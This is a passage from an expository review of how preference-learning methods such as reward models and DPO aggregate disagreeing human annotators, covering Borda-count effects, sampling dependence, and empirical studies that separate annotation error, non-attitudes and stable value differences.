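The left side rises with $r(y)$, so a response with a higher average win rate must get a higher reward. This is harmless when all annotators share one set of Bradley–Terry rewards, because the Borda count and the shared rewards then rank the responses in the same order.

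When annotators differ, the Borda count can rank one response first even though a majority prefers another. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, and all pairs are equally common in the data. A gets 60% of the vote against both B and C, so its average win rate is 60%. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although a majority prefers A to each of the others. A response that a majority prefers to each alternative is called a Condorcet winner, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to choose it among the known defects that preference training inherits from the Borda count.

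If the 40% care much more than the 60%, as in the earlier example, B is the better choice on average. But the reward model would put B first even if the 40% hardly cared, because B is the response that everyone prefers to C.

### The ranking depends on which alternatives are sampled

The order of A and B depends on how often C appears in the data, even though C is nobody's favourite and nobody's preferences change. If C is rare, A stays ahead of B. When A and B are equally common, B overtakes A once C makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses.

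Shirali and colleagues show how small the change can be. In their example, two groups of equal size give three responses these rewards:

| Response | First group | Second group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| $y_2$ | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| $y_3$ | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The developer samples $y_1$ and $y_2$ equally often and $y_3$ rarely. When $y_3$'s share of the sampled responses rises from 0.02 to 0.04, DPO switches from ranking $y_2$ above $y_1$ to ranking $y_1$ above $y_2$. More data would not help, since the result holds with unlimited labels on every pair. However, a small change is enough to reverse the order here because the rewards imply that $y_2$ beats $y_1$ in only about 50.2% of direct comparisons.

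Random error can have the same effect. If the developer samples all three responses equally often, DPO prefers $y_1$. If annotators then become noisier, so that each reward gap counts for half as much in their choices, DPO prefers $y_2$, even though the two groups' preferences have not changed. Annotation noise can therefore change which side of a stable disagreement DPO favours, even if the noise is not biased towards either side.

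To see whether this happens outside invented examples, Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards from answers to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions and calculated Borda counts for different ways of sampling the answer options. Some change in sampling altered the ranking for 306 questions, or 20%, and the top choice for 136. In half of the affected questions, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability from some options to others was enough. On a question about how likely people were to consider an electric car, the Borda count with equal sampling put the third of four options first, although Republicans, Democrats and everyone else each ranked it only second or third. Because these results come from applying a choice model to survey answers, they can't establish how often the problem arises in chatbot data, but they suggest that it is fairly common and that most rankings are not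 affected.

The results of DPO can depend on which responses are compared most often even when everyone shares the same rewards, so this dependence doesn't by itself show that people disagree. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) give an example in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. Three responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the language model has one adjustable parameter, which can only make the first response more likely and the second less likely, or the reverse. If most of the data compare the first response with the third, DPO raises the probability of the first and makes the second, which is the best, less likely than it was before training. Real language models have billions of parameters, but there are vastly more possible responses, so Gopalan and colleagues expect that these models usually can't represent the true rewards exactly either.

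### Which way of combining preferences is well defined

Shirali and colleagues also ask what a developer should aim for instead if one model has to serve groups with different rewards. This is hard because choices reveal only differences in reward. Adding 10 to every reward in one group changes none of its choices, so no amount of choice data can rule out the higher numbers. So a sensible rule for combining the groups' rewards should give the same ranking with or without the extra 10.

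A rule that maximises the reward of the worst-off group fails this test. Suppose that in the 60/40 example, A and B are worth 3 and 2 to the majority, and 0 and 5 to the minority. The lowest reward is 0 for A and 2 for B, so the rule picks B. Adding 10 to both of the minority's rewards would not change anyone's choices, but the lowest reward would then be 3 for A and 2 for B, so the rule would pick A. The weighted average is 1.4 higher for B in both cases, because the extra 10 raises the averages for A and B equally.

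Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the only rules of this kind that pass are affine ones, meaning a weighted sum of the groups' rewards plus a constant. The proof does not determine the weights. They weight people equally as the natural default and acknowledge that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. Their result covers only rules that score a response from the groups' rewards for that response alone. The Borda count, which also depends on the alternatives, passes the test, but its ranking changes with the sampling. The test also allows for an unknown constant in each group's rewards, but not an unknown scale. If researchers could multiply the minority's rewards by any positive number without contradicting the data, as they can when people vote without error, the weighted sum would no longer give a fixed ranking.

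### When one model has to serve everyone

A developer could accept all this and still defend the pooled ranking. Shirali and colleagues say a single policy for all users is needed when a model can't tell which kind of user it is dealing with, or when a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. The Borda count is a recognised voting rule, and it limits the influence of people with very intense preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues criticise it for neglecting the students in the Pell Grant example, but concede that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

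The pooled ranking may also be close to the average one in practice. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the two rankings are the same if people's departures from the average are independent across responses, have the same spread for each response, and meet a mild condition on their distribution. Shirali and colleagues simulated three groups that preferred long, short and medium-length texts, respectively. A reward model trained on anonymous labels matched the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs. Training only on labels that all three groups agreed on raised this to 93.9%. For DPO the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%, so ignoring the groups accounted for only a small part of its errors.

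This defence assumes that strong feelings are not concentrated on one side. The Pell Grant example fails this equal-spread condition because the people who care most all want the same information. The defence also assumes that the annotators resemble the people who will use the model, that the sampled alternatives are a reasonable set, and that annotators report their preferences honestly. Under the Borda count, annotators can have a reason to misreport. In the three-response example, the 60% could get A ranked first by claiming to prefer C to B.

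Above all, the defence depends on a single answer being needed. That is plausible when people disagree about whether a model should help with something dangerous, but much less plausible when they disagree about how long a pancake recipe should be, because the model can ask or the user can say which they want.

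## The reasons annotators disagree, read from the responses

The two responses in a pair may suggest why annotators disagreed, even though the split vote doesn't. If one response is seven times as long as the other, for example, annotators may have disagreed about length. Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories in four classes. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset, marking every cause that seemed to apply.

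| Class | Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
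| Refusals | Both responses refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Invented facts, broken output and other faults in a response | 14% | 24% |

Complexity here means how much background knowledge a response assumes, and aesthetic taste mostly concerns creative writing. A pair can fall into more than one category, so the columns add up to 161% and 162%, or about 1.6 causes per pair. For example, a pair with one long response with headings and one short, plain response can count under both verbosity and format. Two of the refusal categories seem to record why a response refuses, and the other two seem to record which responses refuse, so a pair can appear under both kinds.

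Zhang and colleagues don't state which sample the percentages come from, but 19 of the 20 are even numbers, which suggests 50 pairs per dataset. With so few pairs, the true share for verbosity in MultiPref could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 52%, and the gap between 14% and 24% for errors could be due to chance. The difference in refusals is too large to be due to chance and probably comes from the prompts, since MultiPref includes some from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

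The coders agreed moderately well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. This measure is strict because two coders match only if they mark exactly the same set of causes. If one marks verbosity and format and the other marks only verbosity, they count as disagreeing. Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, was 0.68 on MultiPref and 0.62 on HelpSteer2 in a version that gives partial credit for overlapping sets.

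### Three of the coded pairs

In a HelpSteer2 pair, the user writes "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a common database program). One response introduces itself as a PostgreSQL server and describes how robust and scalable it is. The other prints the program's command-line prompt, followed by "Now what?" The user might have wanted a character or a simulated command line. The annotators had no way of knowing which, so hiring more of them would only show which guess is more popular. Zhang and colleagues code the user's request as underspecified.

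One MultiPref pair comes closer to a conflict over values. The user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response says physical discipline isn't an acceptable way to train an animal, and the other lists ways to do it. An annotator who objects to hitting animals and one who doesn't could disagree about this pair for as long as they hold those views.

In the third pair, also from HelpSteer2, the user asks for an algorithm to find a generator of a group of integers, meaning a number whose powers produce every member of the group. One response recommends the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers and doesn't solve this problem. Zhang and colleagues put the pair in the errors class and explain that annotators may overlook a fault or differ about how much it matters. An annotator who preferred this response would give the same label whether they overlooked the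 fault, which would be a mistake, or noticed it and preferred the response for another reason, which would not.

### What the coders could not see

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements result from "individual predilections" rather than annotator errors. They say that factors such as complexity, verbosity or an underspecified prompt influence more than 75% of the disagreements. But their categories describe only prompts and responses. The coders had no category for an annotator who misread the instructions, clicked the wrong button, saw no difference or had no opinion, so they could not have found that such cases were common.

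The errors class is therefore easy to misread. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) cites the study as evidence that annotation error accounts for fewer than 25% of the disagreements, but the study doesn't measure this. The 14% and 24% refer to pairs with a faulty response, and an annotator can also be careless on a pair whose responses differ in length.

The coders also looked only at diverging pairs. Two responses to the same prompt nearly always differ somewhat in length, so a coder explaining a disagreement can often point to verbosity. If the coders had found an equally noticeable difference in length in 40% of the pairs on which annotators agreed, verbosity would explain very little. The coders' agreement with one another doesn't show that verbosity mattered, because all three could notice the same difference and be wrong about whether it influenced the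 annotators.

They also did not ask the annotators for their reasons. Even asking might not have revealed them, judging by an experiment with 50 people that Wu (2026) reports in *Aligning to Illusions*. The participants compared pairs of responses and explained each choice on a separate page. In four trials per person, this page showed the response they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected. They noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps.

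One participant compared two answers to the question of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that explained the link with the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other answer, which claims that Lucifer is itself a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised this answer for giving "specific and accurate information".

The experiment shows that people can give a sensible reason for a choice they didn't make, but it doesn't prove that their original choices were arbitrary. Some participants who missed a swap gave reasons that fitted the response they had really chosen, which suggests they remembered something about it. The page never showed the two responses side by side, and Wu didn't ask anyone to choose again. Zhang and colleagues' coders had even less information than these participants, because they were reconstructing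 other people's reasons from the responses alone.

Even if the coders were right about every pair, most of the disagreement they found isn't strictly about values. The most common categories concern length and layout. The coders attributed about a fifth of diverging pairs to underspecified prompts, where annotators often made different guesses about what an absent user wanted. Safety accounts for 16% in MultiPref and none in HelpSteer2.

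The scheme may miss some conflicts of opinion, though, because it has no category for responses that take different positions on a debatable question. Xu and colleagues give an example from MultiPref in which the user asks whether a language model would need a body to be sentient. One response answers no, and the other calls it an open question. Two annotators preferred different responses.

The study gives reason not to treat a minority label as a mistake simply because it is in the minority. In most of the pairs, the responses differ in ways that reasonable people could weigh differently, so annotators can disagree without anyone making a mistake. It is also unlikely that all the annotators of a diverging pair were nearly indifferent, because a pair counts as diverging only if at least one of them had a significant preference. The study does not show how many of these preferences would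 last, or how many of the opposing labels came from annotators who were nearly indifferent.

### Accepting more than one response

Annotators can also seem to disagree when each would have been satisfied with either response. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *Hidden Consensus*, a study of 20 people in Malaysia. Participants judged whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable, rather than choosing a winner, and wrote a short justification. They could accept all of the responses or none. Three participants judged each of the 107 prompts, for a total of 963 ratings.

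On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more of the three participants. Another 21 prompts had exactly one such response, and one had none. Individual participants accepted more than one response in 70% of cases.

One prompt was about showing solidarity with Gaza at work. All three participants accepted a response with pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations. If an ordinary preference dataset had asked them to choose between these responses, the two people who accepted both might have picked different ones, and the dataset would have recorded a disagreement. A developer could easily conclude that they wanted incompatible things, even though either response would have suited both of them.

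A person can find both responses acceptable and still strongly prefer one. Chua and colleagues didn't ask for a preference, so their study can't show how often annotators would have split if forced to choose, or how many of those splits would have reflected only a slight preference.

The 79% is also weaker evidence of consensus than it seems. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses, or 65%. If each of them had accepted responses at random at that rate, a given response would have won over at least two of three people about 72% of the time:

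$$0.65^3 + 3 \times 0.65^2 \times 0.35 \approx 0.72$$

Replacing 0.65 with 0.72 in the same calculation gives about an 80% chance that at least two of the three responses reach this threshold. Chua and colleagues' result is therefore almost exactly what random acceptance would produce. On the stricter measure, all three participants accepted at least two of the same responses on 21.5% of prompts, only slightly above the roughly 18% expected by chance. The result shows that participants often accepted several responses, but not that they agreed on which ones.

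Chua and colleagues also report that choosing a single winner distorts the ranking of the responses. The first response wins on 57 prompts and the second on 36, although participants accepted the second slightly more often overall (220 times against 212). But 44 prompts had a tie for first place, so the first response's lead could come largely from the tie-breaking rule, which the researchers do not specify.

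The setting matters too. Chua and colleagues took topics from Malaysian online forums and social media and had a language model turn them into prompts where cultural, religious or regional background might affect what is acceptable. They told participants that there was no single correct answer and that disagreement was expected, which may have encouraged generous ratings. They intended one response to agree with the user, one to disagree and one to stay neutral, but on sensitive topics the models sometimes gave similar, cautious answers, which are easy to accept together. The researchers describe the study as a diagnostic and don't claim that the rate holds for Malaysia as a whole.

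### Keeping disagreement for its own sake

*Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) argues against the idea that every item in a dataset has one correct label. It proposes "crowd truth", in which disagreement among annotators is information about the item, for example a sign that a sentence is ambiguous. On this view, a researcher who keeps only the majority label throws away that useful information.

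According to Xu and colleagues, researchers first treated legitimate disagreement as noise to discard, then as a signal that could improve a model's performance, and should now treat it as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*). Their argument starts from the growing influence of language models on what people believe and decide. If human judgments enter these models through preference data, then reducing several people's labels to one leaves some of those people out.

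The last two attitudes can lead to different decisions. Someone who values disagreement only as a signal has no reason to keep it if a model trained on majority labels performs better. Xu and colleagues would still want to keep it, because they think a model should reflect the variety of human values even if that takes more money or computing power.

One objection to keeping every label is that some are mistakes. A label from a misclick represents nobody's perspective. Xu and colleagues accept this and want dataset builders to reduce misclicks and misread instructions through better interfaces, training and guidelines, but they concede that errors are still difficult to tell from legitimate disagreement in practice. Non-attitudes, which are answers that don't reflect a real preference, are no more worth preserving than misclicks, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should ask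 whether answers are preferences at all before asking how to combine them.

A definition can wrongly class disagreement as either annotation error or plural values. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* counts only differences of degree as disagreement and classes labels that contradict the order of the chosen and rejected responses as annotation errors. Xu and colleagues give a MultiPref example in which a user wants recipes for five blue cocktails. One response starts with the ingredients of a Blue Hawaiian, the other starts with a friendly introduction, and two annotators prefer different ones. It would be odd to say that one of them must have made an error, but it is also a stretch to describe their difference as an expression of plural human values, as Xu and colleagues do when they include matters of style.

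Xu and colleagues treat ties separately from disagreement. When several annotators mark a tie, they agree that they have no preference. The researchers still want to keep tie labels, because some options are about equally good and others can't be ranked against each other.

Their most persuasive proposal is to publish every annotator's label. Nobody then has to decide in advance which labels are errors, and developers can still calculate a majority vote. They also recommend recruiting annotators as carefully as survey researchers recruit respondents, and collecting ratings as well as comparisons. For cases that need a single answer, they point to courts, which issue one binding ruling by majority and record the dissenting opinions.

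### Asking annotators to review their reasons

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) developed a way to separate errors from legitimate disagreement by having annotators check their own explanations. They tested it on natural language inference, a task in which annotators decide whether one statement makes another true, makes it false or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote a sentence to justify each label, giving 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, they reviewed all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if the annotators who gave it rejected all their own explanations for it.

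In one item, the first statement is that newspaper preprints, a kind of advertising insert, might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second is that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neither" because the first statement gives no maximum price, and everyone accepted their reasons. One annotator justified "true" by writing "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper", but all four annotators, including the one who wrote it, later rejected that reason.

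The remaining annotator had chosen "false" because the text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5. On review, this annotator rejected their own explanation, although two of the others thought it made sense. By the study's rule, "false" is therefore an error. But the annotator had just read the other explanations and may have been persuaded by them. In that case, the first label was a considered judgment that later changed.

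In a study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, annotators stood by 89% of their own explanations. Of the 878 distinct labels across the 500 items, 129 (15%) were errors. After the researchers removed the rejected explanations and their labels, Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50. A lot of disagreement remained, as items still had 1.5 different labels on average, down from about 1.8. These rates may not hold for ordinary data, because the items came from a collection limited to those on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

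Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed these reviews to see whether the remaining disagreement came from hard items or from lasting differences between annotators. They modelled the log-odds that annotator $k$ accepts an explanation written by annotator $i$ for item $j$ as

$$\alpha + u_i + v_k + w_j + z_{ik}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the average level of acceptance, $u_i$ is how acceptable the writer's explanations generally are, $v_k$ is how lenient the reviewer is, and $w_j$ is how easily reviewers accept explanations for that item. $z_{ik}$ measures whether a reviewer is especially inclined to accept a particular writer's explanations. A large variance for this term would suggest that some annotators share a way of reading the statements and others don't.

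Chew and colleagues conclude that the data fit individual interpretations better than a single shared truth, but their results give only limited support for this. By their own test, individual interpretations should make the variances for writers and for combinations of writer and reviewer much larger than the variance for items. Both are smaller, at 0.02 for writers and 0.23 for combinations, compared with 0.94 for items. The largest variance, 1.16, is for reviewers, because some of the four were stricter than others.

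Another of their results fits the conclusion better. On ambiguous items, annotators were much more likely to differ from the consensus, but their odds of later rejecting their own label were about a third lower than on other items. They seem to have thought their own readings were sound. Chew and colleagues caution that even a consistent pattern of who agrees with whom wouldn't prove that several answers are correct, because two annotators may share a bad rule of thumb or have learned from the same examples.

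No published study seems to have applied this two-round procedure to preference pairs, although Weber-Genzel and colleagues expect it to be useful beyond their task. It would take a lot of annotator time. In their study, each of the four annotators spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or roughly 20 minutes of combined work per item.

The procedure might well catch the annotator who trusted the Sieve of Eratosthenes, since a reviewer who knows some number theory would reject the explanation. It would help less with matters of taste, because a reviewer has no grounds to reject a reason like "I prefer the shorter answer", even if the same annotator would choose the longer one next month.

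## Whether annotators repeat their answers, and whether answers follow groups

Researchers can learn much more about a split vote by showing the same people the same pairs again and comparing how often each person repeats an answer with how often two people agree. Annotation noise lowers both rates, while stable differences between people lower only how often they agree.

### What the two rates imply together

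Suppose any two annotators agree on 63% of the pairs in a dataset, as in HH-RLHF. The simplest explanation is that everyone shares one preference on each pair and that each label is wrong with the same probability $e$, independently of all other labels. Two labels then match if both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement between people, $B$, is

$$B = (1-e)^2 + e^2 = 1 - 2e(1-e)$$

An agreement of 0.63 requires $e$ to be about 0.245. The calculation is the same if one person gives both labels on different days, so the repeat agreement, $R$, should also be 0.63.

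Now suppose researchers repeat the pairs and people give the same answer 85% of the time. Putting 0.85 into the same formula gives an error rate of only about 0.08. If everyone shared one preference, errors this rare would produce 85% agreement between people too, so an agreement of 63% means that people want different things. Let $p$ be the share of people with a lasting preference for the more popular response. Two people picked at random want the same response with probability $s = p^2 + (1-p)^2$, and if they do, their labels match at the rate $R$. If they want different responses, their labels match only when exactly one of them makes an error, which happens at the rate $1-R$:

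$$B = sR + (1-s)(1-R), \qquad \text{so} \qquad (2p-1)^2 = \frac{2B-1}{2R-1}$$

With $B = 0.63$ and $R = 0.85$, $p$ is about 0.80. Other repeat rates give very different values of $p$ with agreement between people still at 63%.

| Repeat agreement | Error rate | Lasting split between people |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 0.245 | 100/0 |
| 68% | 0.20 | 92/8 |
| 75% | 0.15 | 86/14 |
| 85% | 0.08 | 80/20 |
| 100% | 0 | 75/25 |

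A single round of labels would look the same in every row, with a vote share of about 75% for the more popular response.

The last column assumes that all pairs are alike, which they won't be. With 85% repeat agreement, people might have no lasting disagreement on 37% of the pairs and split 50/50 on the other 63%. Error rates can also vary from pair to pair. If people repeated themselves perfectly on 70% of pairs and tossed a coin on the other 30%, repeat agreement would still average 85%. A developer would want to know which pairs people answered at random, but those pairs can't be identified from the average.

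Careless annotators can also make disagreement look more stable than it is. Suppose everyone has the same preferences, but half of the annotators never make an error and the other half answer at random. Two people then agree 62.5% of the time, while people repeat their own answers 75% of the time on average. The formula would give a lasting split of about 85/15, even though there is no lasting disagreement. But if two people agree on 63% of pairs and nobody does worse than chance, differences in care can raise repeat agreement to about 75% at most. If repeat agreement is 85%, some of the disagreement must be lasting.

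People may also remember a pair and repeat their answer to seem consistent. This may matter less than one would expect, because 39 of the 50 participants in Wu's experiment with swapped responses missed all four swaps, which suggests that they didn't remember their choices well. Some may have noticed but said nothing, however. Habit can also look like preference, since someone who always clicks the response on the left will choose the same response each time unless researchers swap the positions.

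Even a good repeat test can't distinguish between errors, near-indifference and having no preference, because all three make people change their answers. It also can't distinguish a stable preference from a consistent misreading of the instructions.

### Repeat tests on people's judgments

Researchers measure annotators' agreement with themselves far less often than their agreement with each other (Shvets, 2026, *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*). *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies whether people like answers that draw on stored information about them, includes one small test with real pairwise choices. Participants compared pairs of new answers to queries they had once put to ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair used the stored information. Ten participants returned three days later and judged some of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

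| First answer | Same response preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

These rates are low for a task that should favour consistency. The queries were the participants' own, so they knew what they had wanted better than any hired annotator would. The researchers had also picked pairs with substantial differences, so the two answers were probably not nearly identical. But the form allowed "about the same", so some of the 24 failures may have been moves to a tie rather than reversals. With 75 comparisons from only ten people, the true rate could easily be 57% or 79%, and the gap between slight and strong preferences could be due to chance.

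If HH-RLHF annotators also repeated their answers 68% of the time, a lasting split of only 92/8 would be enough to explain their 63% agreement. The two rates come from different people and tasks, so this is not an estimate for HH-RLHF. But without knowing the repeat rate, we can't infer from 63% agreement that there is much pluralistic disagreement.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found a pattern closer to stable differences between annotators. Its annotators rated how similar two model responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a substantial delay and in reverse order, every rating was within one point of the original. Different annotators agreed only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.37 for overall similarity. However, within one point is a lenient standard, since two random picks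 on a five-point scale meet it 52% of the time. People may also be more consistent when judging similarity than when choosing which response they prefer.

Expertise doesn't guarantee consistency. Shvets studied one expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, such as "negotiation" or "return". The expert repeated the work after gaps of five weeks to ten months. Although the expert had invented the labels, kappa for them between rounds was only 0.17 to 0.29. In two of the myths, the expert went through much the same labels each time but often started them one step earlier or later. So low repeat agreement doesn't always mean an annotator answered at random.

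Asking a question twice shows whether a person switched answers, but not whether they usually prefer one side. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), participants attended ten sessions over two weeks and answered the same questions about which patient should receive a kidney, with only the order changing. Ten answers can distinguish someone who chooses the same patient nine times from someone who chooses each patient five times. Repeating preference pairs in this way would help to distinguish a weak preference from a non-attitude.

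### Repeated items in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated and nearly repeated items in two existing datasets, PRISM and *PluriHarms* (2026). In PRISM, people talk with language models and score the responses. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100, without showing them any responses.

Neither analysis uses choices between two responses, which can stay the same even when scores change. An annotator who scores every response 20 points lower on a bad day gives inconsistent scores but still ranks the responses in the same order.

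Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model's measure of similarity to find pairs of near-matching items that the same person had rated. They called two ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate pairs of ratings | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
| Average difference | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |
| Median annotator's own rate of inconsistency | 56% | 37% |

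The PRISM figures are hard to reconcile. A fifth of all candidate pairs are inconsistent, but the median annotator is inconsistent on more than half. A robustness check with the same similarity threshold has 43,933 candidate pairs, 55% of them inconsistent, and the researchers don't explain why the main analysis has only 683. Many of the additional pairs may contain different responses to similar prompts, in which case a 15-point difference would often mean that the annotator liked one response better.

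Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts and responses. Ghafouri and colleagues kept 44 in which the responses also came from the same model, and sorted them by likely cause. They considered the type of content, the quality of the response, the pattern of scores, whether reasonable criteria conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about the exchange.

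| Likely cause | Cases | Average difference | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | 36.5 | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Preference constructed on the spot | 14 (32%) | 33.1 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | 31.0 | A response that only repeats the prompt: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | 22.0 | A response agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 |

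Every case in the table was selected for a large difference, so these percentages don't describe annotators' answers in general. If annotators had scored 95% of all repeated greetings consistently, the other 5% would still have produced a table like this. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are. They also don't report how many identical items received similar scores, so their analysis gives no repeat rate for the formula.

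The classes depend more on the coders' view of the content than on how people rated it. The average difference is nearly the same for non-attitudes and constructed preferences, and the two classes differ mostly in whether the coders could imagine a reason to care. The coders classed all 18 cases of generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, along with seven of the eight factual cases. They present this pattern as support for their scheme, but it partly follows from the scheme itself, which treats the lack of a plausible basis for a preference as one sign of a non-attitude.

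Annotators may have had reason to score some identical items differently. One person scored a polite "You're welcome" 100 on one occasion and 50 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues point out elsewhere that PRISM annotators judge responses holistically, as part of a whole conversation, so this person may have been reacting to the advice that came before.

The cases also give little support to the claim that these problems are worst for value-laden content. Only four of the 44 cases involve such content, and the coders classed three of those as constructed preferences and none as non-attitudes. The analysis gives good reason to leave greetings out of preference data, since a label on a greeting can hardly mean anything, but it doesn't show that people lack preferences about contested questions.

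### Reworded prompts in PluriHarms

No one rated the same PluriHarms prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared seven pairs of similar prompts. They judged three to be the same request in different words. In 16.7% of the 281 observations on those three, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points.

| Request | Average rating for each wording | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
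|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

One person rated the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. But the prompts may not be equivalent, since annotators as a group also found one much worse. That one is about how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, while the milder one is about maximising power output. A single researcher decided which prompts counted as equivalent.

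The app prompts are better evidence of instability. Their average ratings are almost equal, yet more than a fifth of annotators changed their rating by over 30 points, so increases and decreases must have largely cancelled out. The Goldman Sachs questions are weak evidence about consistency, because nearly everyone rated both close to zero.

In the remaining four pairs, the researchers expected one prompt to receive a higher rating, for example because it asked for more graphic detail about animal abuse. Their appendix defines a difference of more than 15 points in the expected direction as consistent, and about 106 observations meet that definition. The earlier count of 240 inconsistent ratings therefore seems to include about 106 that the later analysis treats as correct. Only 31 of the 392 observations on these four pairs clearly went in the wrong direction.

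### Consistent annotators or strict ones

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistent annotators change the majority label. To score each person, they grouped the prompts by theme, such as child harm or privacy, and divided the variance of a person's ratings within a theme by the variance they would expect if they drew the same number of that person's ratings at random:

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance within the theme}}{\text{expected variance in a random set of the person's ratings}}$$

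Annotators with a ratio well below 1 count as consistent. Those below the median ratio rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than those above it, and the correlation between an annotator's ratio and average rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators are systematically more permissive.

The ratio does not measure whether anyone would repeat an answer. Li and colleagues designed the prompts to range from harmless to clearly harmful, so a careful annotator should give different ratings within a theme. Suppose one person rates six prompts about child harm at 100 each, and another rates them 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 according to severity. If both use the whole scale elsewhere, the first person gets a ratio of zero and looks perfectly consistent, while the second looks less consistent, even if each would repeat their own ratings exactly a month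 later.

Strict annotators may therefore look consistent because their ratings reach the top of the scale. Dividing by each person's own overall variation partly corrects for this. Someone who rates all 150 prompts between 90 and 100 varies little within themes but also little overall, so the ratio stays near 1. The correction doesn't work for someone who reaches the top only in the most serious themes, as in the example, and strict annotators will do that more often. Ghafouri and colleagues do not test for this, so some of the correlation with permissiveness may be a product of the scale.

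They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts, but their appendix gives a smaller figure. There, they repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and labeled a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the annotators changed the label on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The published figure may come from adding these counts, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%.

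The filter removes half of the annotators, not just a few unreliable ones. Removing a random half would also flip some labels, but Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many. Li and colleagues aimed 64% of their prompts at the middle of the harm scale, where a panel of five can easily reach either verdict. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by the ratio would produce a better reward model.

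Some of their other results suggest that people were not answering at random. Most annotators had an average ratio below 1, so their ratings within a theme were more alike than a random set. The ratio varied more between themes than between annotators, and age, education, politics and personality barely predicted it. A developer therefore couldn't remove the problem by screening out a certain kind of person.

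### Inattention and richer noise models

A simpler explanation for all of this is that annotators weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and are consistent on unambiguous items, and that inconsistency depends on the wording and type of content. The result about attention checks would be strong evidence against inattention, but Ghafouri and colleagues report no figures for it. The dependence on content doesn't rule out inattention, because people may well pay less attention to a greeting than to a question about slavery.

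Ghafouri and colleagues take more seriously the objection that better statistics could handle the problem, for example by adding a reliability value for each annotator or effects for each item to the Bradley–Terry model. They accept that such models exist but argue that different causes call for different remedies. In their view, developers should discard non-attitudes, ask better questions where people construct their preferences, fix the form or screen annotators where people misunderstand the task, and train on genuine preferences. A model with a single noise scale can't distinguish answers that contain no information about values from answers that contain some when the wording is held fixed.

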